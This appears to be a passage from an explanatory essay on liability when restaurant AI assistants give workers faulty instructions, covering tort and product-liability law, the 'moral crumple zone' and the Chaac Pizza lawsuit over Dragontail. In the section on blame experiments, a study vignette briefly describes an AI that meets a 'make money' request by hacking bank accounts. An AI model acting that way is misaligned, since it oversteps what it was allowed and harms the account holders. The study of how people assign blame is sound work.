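In the United States, the guest would normally claim against the restaurant. An employer is generally liable for the carelessness of employees doing their jobs, and most states also hold a restaurant liable for selling contaminated food even if nobody was careless. The owner therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the AI system's instruction. The guest could also sue the worker, but seldom would, because the worker has little money. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by obeying the employer's directions, unless the employee believed at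 the time that the directions were unlawful.

Whether the franchisor also has to pay usually depends on how much control it had over the activity that caused the harm. A franchisor that only licensed its name and recipes would have a good defence, but one that wrote the cleaning manual and made every restaurant use the headset would have a much weaker one.

A claim against the vendor is less certain. The guest could argue that the vendor was negligent in not testing the new model. She could also try product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to pick and eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not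 a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be one too if it fails to do what it was designed for. The guest and the vendor would therefore dispute whether the assistant is more like the charts or the encyclopedia.

In the EU, national law decides when employers are liable for their employees' mistakes, and they usually are. A restaurant may also be liable as the producer of the milkshake. A new EU directive on product liability expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product or component without proving carelessness, and the maker can't exclude that liability by contract.

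But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the vendor has an argument similar to the mushroom publisher's. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The guest's best reply would be that the software malfunctioned, rather than just giving bad advice, because the manual was correct and the software failed to reproduce it.

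Contracts then move the cost between the companies. Suppose the guest's claim comes to $60,000. The owner pays the vendor $200 a month for the assistant, and their contract, like many software contracts, limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $2,400. The franchise agreement also requires the owner to reimburse the franchisor for claims that arise from running the restaurant. The owner, or the owner's insurer, would then bear at least $57,600, or 96% of the cost, even though the vendor could have prevented the illness most easily.

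The $2,400 limit doesn't bind the guest, who never signed the contract, so the vendor might still have to pay her directly. A large chain could negotiate an exception for injuries, but the owner of one restaurant probably couldn't. German courts are fairly strict about such limits in standard terms and would protect that owner better than most American courts would.

If the sanitiser burned the worker, workers' compensation insurance in most of the United States would cover her treatment and part of her lost wages, regardless of fault. In exchange, she generally couldn't sue her employer, though she could still sue the vendor.

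### The moral crumple zone

A worker who takes instructions through a headset may lose her job even if she never has to compensate the guest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a person who had limited control over such a system. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage that The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* quotes.

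*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a death in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The example is not entirely clear-cut, because US accident investigators found that the driver had been distracted by her phone, so she had some control and did not use it. Elish's idea still explains why a person whose job was to watch a machine for hours ended up in court when the machine had also failed to recognise the woman.

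Elish also points out that certification can shift blame onto people. If an autopilot has not malfunctioned in a way its certification covers, the pilot seems to be the only one who can have failed. Restaurants could easily make the same mistake. If a headset was switched on, recognised the question and answered within two seconds, a manager filling in an incident form may find that "staff error" is the only option that fits. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that calling a design "human-in-the-loop" can shift liability to users and contractors. A worker who is given this title without the time, knowledge and authority to oversee the system is mainly there to take the blame.

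Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame the human or the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a bad moral outcome, participants held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if they had a human teammate. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user. They also rated it as better able to foresee the outcome, with an average score of 68 against the user's 38.

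The AI in the second story chose a crime that the user had not asked for, so the result may have little bearing on a worker who carries out the software's instruction herself. The experiment with teams is somewhat closer to kitchen work. But nobody in either experiment was an employee whose manager had to tell a guest's family what had gone wrong.

### A worker who obeyed and a worker who refused

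The new worker who followed the eight steps fits Elish's description well. She had almost no control over the assistant's instructions and no reason to doubt them, so if the owner fires her, she takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. The description would fit less well if she had cleaned the machine 200 times and noticed the missing rinse. She would have known enough to prevent the illness, and would deserve some of the blame along with the vendor.

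Suppose a worker hears the same eight steps, remembers the rinse from a previous job and does it anyway. No guest falls ill, but she finishes late and the record shows that she departed from the instructions. If her manager reprimands her, she is punished for correcting a fault that nobody else has noticed, and her colleagues have a reason to obey next time. This isn't quite a moral crumple zone, because there was no accident to blame on her.

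A worker can also refuse a correct instruction. If the assistant gives all nine steps and she skips the rinse because she thinks the assistant made it up, she has control over the result, and calling her a moral crumple zone would understate her responsibility. But if the assistant had invented steps twice that week and the manager had kept using it, her distrust was reasonable and the manager shares the blame.

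These workers can be judged fairly only by what they knew when they acted. That is difficult after an accident, when everybody knows about the missing rinse and it seems obvious that the worker should have known too.

### Records that clear staff

Activity records can show what a worker knew only if they include the instructions the software gave her. Suppose the restaurant's log shows that the new worker started cleaning at 10:30 pm and tapped "done" at 10:45, while the manual allows 20 minutes. The log alone makes her look careless. If the vendor has also kept the text of the assistant's answer, the owner can see that it left out a five-minute rinse, which accounts for the whole gap. If the answer contained all nine steps, the text would count against her.

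A record that contains only the worker's taps can show that she was slow, late or too quick, but it can rarely show that the instruction was wrong. At the West Coast hotel, the app's records showed who had handled the guest's missing suitcase but could not clear him. A fairer record would include the exact instruction, the time, the versions of the model and the manual, and any objection the worker raised. If she had asked the manager about the rinse and he had told her to carry on, a log entry of that exchange could save her job.

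The record also has to last until the deadline to sue has passed, which in the United States is commonly two or three years after an injury, depending on the state. If the vendor deletes the assistant's answers after 30 days and the restaurant keeps its staff's taps for years, the restaurant will still have the evidence against a worker but not what the assistant told them. A restaurant could avoid this by having the vendor preserve everything from the previous week as soon as a guest reports an illness.

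The worker may not be able to get the record, because her employer and the vendor hold it. In the EU, data protection law gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which would probably include her questions to the headset. The new product liability directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses. But the directive mainly helps an injured guest and does little for a worker facing dismissal.

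### What Chaac says Dragontail changed

The most detailed public dispute about accountability for restaurant software concerns slow pizza service. In May 2026, Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 Pizza Hut restaurants in the north-eastern United States, sued Pizza Hut for at least $100 million over software called Dragontail. No court has tested the claims in the company's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026).

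Dragontail connects a restaurant's kitchen screens, its tills and the dispatch of delivery drivers. It helps staff time and sequence their work and plans delivery routes, according to *Pizza Hut franchisee claims $100 million losses from 'cascading operational breakdowns'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Yum! Brands, which then owned Pizza Hut, agreed to buy Dragontail in May 2021 for A$93.5 million, or about US$72.5 million, PPC Land reported. Pizza Hut finished introducing Dragontail to Chaac's restaurants in the summer of 2024, when the system reached New York.

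Chaac has no delivery drivers of its own. For orders from Pizza Hut's website and app, it relies entirely on DoorDash, a delivery company whose drivers choose which orders to accept. Chaac says that its managers used to enter each order into a DoorDash tablet by hand and could keep out drivers with low ratings. According to the petition, Dragontail let DoorDash see when each pizza went into the oven and when the next ones would be ready, and drivers began waiting up to 15 minutes to collect several orders at once. They could also see which customers had tipped badly or were paying cash, and turned those orders down, so the pizzas sat until another driver came.

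If Chaac is right, the drivers were responding sensibly to new information. Suppose a delivery pays $8 and a round trip takes 20 minutes, so a driver who carries one order at a time earns $24 an hour. If she waits 8 minutes for a second order to a nearby address, and the longer trip takes 25 minutes, she earns $16 in 33 minutes, or about $29 an hour, but the first customer's pizza has 8 more minutes to get cold.

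Chaac gives these figures for what followed:

| Measure | Before Dragontail | After Dragontail |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered within 30 minutes | More than 90% | About 50% |
| Time from oven to leaving the restaurant | Under 5 minutes | Up to 20 minutes |
| Sales growth, New York City | 10.19% | −9.78% in the third quarter of 2024 |
| Sales growth, Maryland and Washington, DC | 14.33%, over 36 months | −1.1% |
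| Sales growth, Pennsylvania | 7.22%, over 36 months | −0.43% |

Even the lower delivery figure meets Pizza Hut's standard that restaurants deliver at least 40% of orders within 30 minutes. Pizza Hut also allows no more than 20% of orders to take longer than 45 minutes. Chaac says delivery times rose above 45 minutes but doesn't give the share of orders that took that long, so its figures don't show whether it broke the second rule.

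### Other explanations for the fall in sales

Pizza Hut's sales at existing restaurants had already been falling since the last quarter of 2023, and Americans were buying less pizza generally, the trade publication Restaurant Dive reported. KYMA's *Yum! Brands completes sale of Pizza Hut* (2026) reports that the chain had also been losing out to Domino's and delivery apps. Chaac's growth began in early 2020, when the pandemic led many people to order food at home, so some of it might have faded anyway.

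These trends don't easily explain the fall in New York sales. Chaac says sales fell in 2025 by about 1% across the chain and about 10% in its New York restaurants. The New York drop also began in the quarter when the software arrived, and customers could plausibly go elsewhere when their pizzas wait 20 minutes for a driver.

The case is weaker in the other markets, where sales after Dragontail fell about as much as the chain's did in 2025, or less. Earlier growth there may also have been slower than it looks, because the petition doesn't make clear whether the 14.33% in Maryland and Washington is an annual rate or a 36-month total, which would be about 4.6% a year.

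Pizza Hut also replaced Chaac's own contract with DoorDash with a national one. Chaac complains that this took away its ability to manage drivers, yet elsewhere in the petition it calls Dragontail "the only significant change in its business". The new contract could have slowed deliveries even with the old tablets. The distinction between the two changes may not matter much for Chaac's claim, since Pizza Hut made both decisions, but it matters a lot to another restaurant evaluating the software.

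Pizza Hut probably has the data to check whether delivery times rose when Dragontail arrived or when the DoorDash contract changed. The software reached different states at different times, so an analyst could compare the timing in each one. Franchisees with their own drivers would make a useful comparison, because Chaac argues that Dragontail was designed for them. Pizza Hut could also hide upcoming orders from drivers at half of Chaac's restaurants for a month and see whether the pizzas left sooner.

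The OECD's *AI System Failures Cause Major Losses for Starbucks and Pizza Hut*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the delays and the $100 million loss as facts, although the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

### What the franchise agreement requires

Chaac's only legal claim is that Pizza Hut broke their franchise agreement of February 2020. The agreement lets Pizza Hut change its standards and required technology, but it must use "reasonable business judgment" and consider the whole system's long-term interests in good faith. Chaac argues that no reasonable franchisor would have forced this software on restaurants without their own drivers, or kept it there as deliveries slowed. It also alleges that Pizza Hut trained its managers only to enter orders, ignored requests for help and failed to hold DoorDash to any standard of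 speed.

Several of the clauses Chaac cites support its case less than its petition suggests. One provides that Pizza Hut "may from time to time" offer support in the field, which does not commit it to doing so. Another makes adequate delivery service essential to the agreement, but Chaac has the duty to provide that service. A franchisor can also reasonably judge that software is good for 6,500 restaurants even if it is bad for 111 of them. Chaac's best answer is that the agreement also lets Pizza Hut vary its standards for particular franchisees, so Pizza Hut could have exempted Chaac and kept the software elsewhere.

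The companies also dispute what each of them knew. Chaac says it objected to Dragontail, and that Pizza Hut could see the worsening figures and did nothing. But Chaac also says it only recently discovered that the software had caused its decline. If the company running the restaurants needed well over a year to find the cause, Pizza Hut can argue that it had no reason to see it sooner. Chaac can reply that Pizza Hut could compare figures from thousands of restaurants, while Chaac had only its own.

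In May, Pizza Hut said it was reviewing the claim and would "respond through the appropriate legal channels", according to Restaurant Business' *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech*. Food On Demand reported that the company broadly denied the allegations in a court filing on 8 June. Ryan Palmer, a franchise lawyer quoted in the Food On Demand article, expects any precedent from the case to concern how franchisors introduce technology, including training and accommodations, rather than whether they may require it.

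The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* listed no decision in the case as of 19 November 2026, though the parties could have settled privately or the judge could have issued unpublished orders. Yum! has sold Pizza Hut, except in mainland China, to LongRange Capital for about $1.5 billion, according to QSR Web's *Yum! Brands completes U.S. sale of Pizza Hut* (2026). Chaac sued Pizza Hut, not Yum!, DoorDash or the drivers, so the sale alone doesn't end the case. If Chaac wins, the terms of the sale may decide whether the cost falls on Yum!, which bought Dragontail, or on LongRange, which had no part in choosing it.
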